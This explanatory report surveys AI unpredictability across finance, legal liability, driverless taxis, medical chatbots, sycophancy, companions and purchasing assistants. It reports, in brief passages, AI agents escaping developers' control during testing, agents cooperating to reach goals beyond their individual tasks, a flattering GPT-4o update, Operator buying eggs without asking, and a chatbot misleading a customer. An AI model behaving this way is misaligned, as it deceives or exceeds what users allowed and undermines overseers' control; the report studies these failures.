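Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2025 that AI in trading might lead to manipulation or systemic instability (FindKnowDo, *Fed Governor Says Central Banks Must Keep Pace*). On 16 November 2026, he raised concerns about traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). He also said that greater reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like trading that disrupts markets (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

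Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden has also warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and said they might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered agents that interact across institutions.

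These officials were describing what could happen, not a crash that AI agents had already caused. Reuters reports that 87% of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but the worries it lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a slowdown in AI earnings, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents.

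Barr also warned that agents could speed up bank runs by moving customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make this unlikely any time soon. Inertia may protect banks less if customers let agents look for better interest rates.

It is hard to forecast how closely trading agents would move together. Random variation between runs would spread out their trades, as would differences in firms' investments and instructions. But randomness doesn't remove a bias that every copy of a model learned from the same data. If many firms used the same model and settings, making each agent's output repeatable could also make their agents more likely to act in unison.

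### Liability for harm that someone should have foreseen

After an AI system causes harm, a court may have to decide whether a company should have foreseen it. In negligence cases, courts in common-law countries such as the United States and Canada generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The answer depends on who makes the forecast and how much effort they can be expected to put into it, as in Zhou and colleagues' definition of unpredictability.

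In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, which the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. When Moffatt brought a claim, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Jake Moffatt, a customer the chatbot had misled, had no reason to doubt one part of the website more than another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone at the airline could have predicted that particular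 answer. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows why a company may struggle to blame its own chatbot.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

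California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It wants a court to make the company change those practices, give up related profits and pay a $2,500 penalty for each violation. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a company spokesman who said that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

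That reply could also help the state, since it is harder to call a problem unforeseeable when every lab recognises it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But their incidents became public only after OpenAI disclosed its own, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI should have known in early July. OpenAI's own alerts in May and June are better evidence. If a court asked only about the kind of harm, Cotra's surprise at the details would probably not help OpenAI much.

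### The foreseeability paradox

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people can't instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, because AI fails in ways that people don't. Developers could foresee more of it by testing, but the law currently gives them the least incentive to do so. If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, for instance, every test it runs could produce evidence against it.

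Rane proposes that courts start by presuming that AI is less predictable than people and unsuitable for decisions that could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing thorough tests of its system's behaviour, including independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. Under this rule, a developer's ignorance of how its system behaves would count against it instead of protecting it.

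This would work best for fairly common faults, since even honest and thorough tests can miss rare ones. Courts would have to decide how much testing is reasonable.

Rane also wants courts to ask whether a person could have overridden the system, but the chance to intervene doesn't settle who is responsible. In a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention. In 2025 the jury assigned about two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla, so it accepted part of this argument, although Rane writes that the jury found it unconvincing.

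### Duties under the EU AI Act

Laws can also give developers an incentive by setting duties before harm occurs. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its later behaviour. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

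These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Act sets no general numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy, so much will depend on technical standards. The list of high-risk uses leaves out ordinary share trading and software development, so Article 15 would not normally cover a trading agent or a coding agent like Replit's. Financial regulators have their own rules for automated trading. Even if the Act covered trading agents, its duties would do little to prevent many firms' agents from failing together, because the duties apply to each system separately.

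### Managing agents like unreliable staff

Companies depend on employees who make mistakes and suppliers who miss deadlines. They manage these risks with spending limits, second signatures, audits and insurance, and seldom try to predict each error. One view is that businesses can treat an AI agent like any other unreliable worker, and that they need good management more than a new science of prediction.

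In the invoice example, suppose 2% of invoices are for more than $10,000, and an employee checks each of these at a cost of $3. If the checks catch every large fraudulent payment, the cost of letting the AI handle the rest alone falls from $15 to about $5 per invoice. Nobody has to predict which invoices will go wrong, because the company knows which payments could do the most damage.

Controls designed for people may not be strict enough for agents. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, argues that risk managers need a more adversarial approach because generative AI is inherently uncertain. The prospect of dismissal or prison may deter a dishonest employee, but an agent has no career to lose. An agent can also repeat or compound a mistake before anyone notices. An engineer quoted by TechTarget describes how one wrong decision can lead an agent to further actions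 that make the situation worse.

Agents that share information are even harder to control. METR found that OpenAI's agents together reached goals that they probably could not have reached alone, partly because some were willing to sacrifice their own tasks. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that work independently, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all.

Insurance also works less well when everyone uses the same system. An insurer can spread the cost of separate mistakes by employees at 100 companies, but if those companies all use the same agent, they might all make a claim on the same day.

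## Personal use: driving, health advice, companions and assistants

A business can test an AI system on thousands of past cases before relying on it, and can pay someone to check its work. A passenger in a driverless taxi or a person asking a chatbot about chest pain can rarely do either. They see only one trip or one answer and may not know enough to recognise a mistake, so their safety depends mostly on what the company providing the system did before they used it.

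### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence that a company can manage unpredictability for the public. Passengers don't have to judge whether the car can handle a trip, because the company decides which areas and roads its cars drive in, and in what weather.

Waymo has widened those limits in stages. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. It now operates in 15 cities. Its expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

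The limits also apply within each region. Until November 2025, Waymo's permit confined its cars in Northern California to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five areas before it suspended them in November 2026, Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In effect, Waymo restricts where its cars can drive instead of predicting how each trip will go.

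Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
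| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These rates imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison has other weaknesses.

Waymo produced its own crash figures. The IIHS study is an independent check, although it covers only about 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies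 count different crashes in different years, so they don't contradict each other, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends on the comparison.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises another objection, that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a collision. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injuries did. This answers that objection well, but the objection that the human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers is stronger. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a taxi would want a comparison with other careful, sober drivers, and Waymo says the mileage data needed for that comparison are hard to obtain.

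The figures also cover a limited range of driving. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get little snow. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths, which is consistent with RAND's estimate that even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles for such a comparison. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the version a passenger will ride in tomorrow.

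### Blackouts, floods and closed lanes

Waymo's most conspicuous failures have come in unusual conditions. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the gridlock. The company paused the service and began giving its cars more information about power cuts.

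A confirmation step that had worked for Waymo in smaller power cuts failed when the whole fleet needed it at once. Some stalled cars also blocked other Waymo cars. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that such a jam may be hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of stalled cars in an earthquake, flood or fire.

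Flooding and roadworks led Waymo to restrict where and when its driverless cars operate. The Next Web (2026) reports that after a Waymo car drove into floodwater in April 2026, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on the software. In May, according to SFist (2026), Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, and paused freeway trips a day later.

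The freeway problems returned on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Potter writes that before California lifts its ban, it wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes a separate recall of all 4,488 vehicles because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already fixed that fault when it filed the recall.

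The closed-lane incidents behind the freeway recall caused no collisions, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeway miles, so the incidents did not affect its crash figures. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate and a recurring, poorly understood fault. Passengers are still fairly well protected, because one company runs every car and can withdraw them all from a type of road. A chatbot's developer can't define a similar set of questions that are safe to ask.

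### Medical advice from chatbots

Much can go wrong between a capable model and a user who asks it about health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

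The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

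The transcripts suggest why. People often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always adopt the models' correct suggestions. The models' answers could also change with small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Zhou and colleagues' definition of unpredictability includes the user as well as the system, and this study supports that choice. A forecaster who knew only how the models scored on their own would have expected nearly everyone to identify a relevant condition. Tests that replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model, did not predict the human results well either.

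The participants were acting out scenarios and had no symptoms of their own, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a developer would have to test them with real people to find out, and most medical benchmarks don't involve real people.

A test of a newer product found similar sensitivity to how a case is described. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions, 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke correctly, but in some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes it recommended an appointment within a day or two.

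In some variations, a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. If the chance of a change were otherwise 5%, it would rise to about 38%. The estimate is imprecise, but even the low end of the interval is a large effect for a remark that a worried family might easily make.

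### The flattering version of GPT-4o

People who use a chatbot for personal advice also depend on its behaviour staying much the same from week to week. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

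OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its pre-release tests did not detect the problem. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. It has since said that it will treat such problems as reasons to block a release even when the numbers look good. It also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

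Flattery can also change how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people discussed personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, which makes this fault hard for an individual user to detect.

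Many users noticed the April update, perhaps because the change was sudden and extreme. A milder version might have stayed in use for months.

### Companions and vulnerable users

Some people talk to chatbots mainly for company. It is hard to tell how this affects them, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use might have made people lonelier, or lonelier people might have used it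 more. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all does harm.

There is better causal evidence on short-term use, and it is favourable. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different activities and found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Months of heavy use could still be harmful even if people feel relief straight after a conversation, and these experiments could not settle that question.

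Averages are also a poor guide to outcomes for the people at greatest risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. A failure affecting one in 1,000 of them would reach about 1,200 people a week. The estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT contributed to these users' distress.

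The safeguards for such users can weaken in long conversations, where they matter most. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company acknowledged that month that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones. A model that passes a test made up of single messages can still respond unsafely after hours of conversation, which is a form of distribution shift.

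### Assistants that spend money and send messages

A personal assistant can act on a mistake before its user sees it. OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and on 2 December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival assistant, Muse, in a month and a half. Far fewer may have let it spend their money.

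The usual safeguard is for the assistant to ask the user before an important action. Before releasing an earlier assistant, Operator, in January 2025, OpenAI measured how reliably the assistant did this. Across 607 tasks involving risky actions, such as payments and emails, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time on average. If each action were independent, a user who gave it ten such tasks would have about a 57% chance of at least one going ahead without a request for confirmation.

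In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed. The purchase did little harm, but the same fault could lead Operator to send a private message to the wrong person, which nobody can undo.

### Do warnings and confirmations help?

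Critics argue that confirmation steps teach people to click "yes". Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and it described approval fatigue as a problem. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. To measure carelessness, researchers would need to know how often people approve harmful requests.

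In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users heeded most warnings about malicious software and fake websites, clicking through between 7% and 23% of them. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with 33% of Firefox's. The design of warnings and the number of false alarms probably affect how often people ignore them.

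Knowing which purchases are risky helps, as it does when checking invoices. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 purchases and one is wrong. If it asks about every purchase, the user has to approve 999 correct ones to catch the mistake. If an assessor could pick out the riskiest 5%, and these contained 80% of all mistakes, the user would see only 50 requests, and on average about one in 60 would be for a wrong purchase. That rate is still low, but the user could stay attentive much more easily over 50 requests than over 1,000.

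Experiments also show that wording and timing can reduce over-reliance. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool began uncertain answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The benefit depends on the model expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong, and current models do this imperfectly.

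Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested stronger measures against overreliance in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the suggestion with an explanation, though they still accepted some. Participants also liked these designs least, which gives a company competing for subscribers a reason to leave them out.
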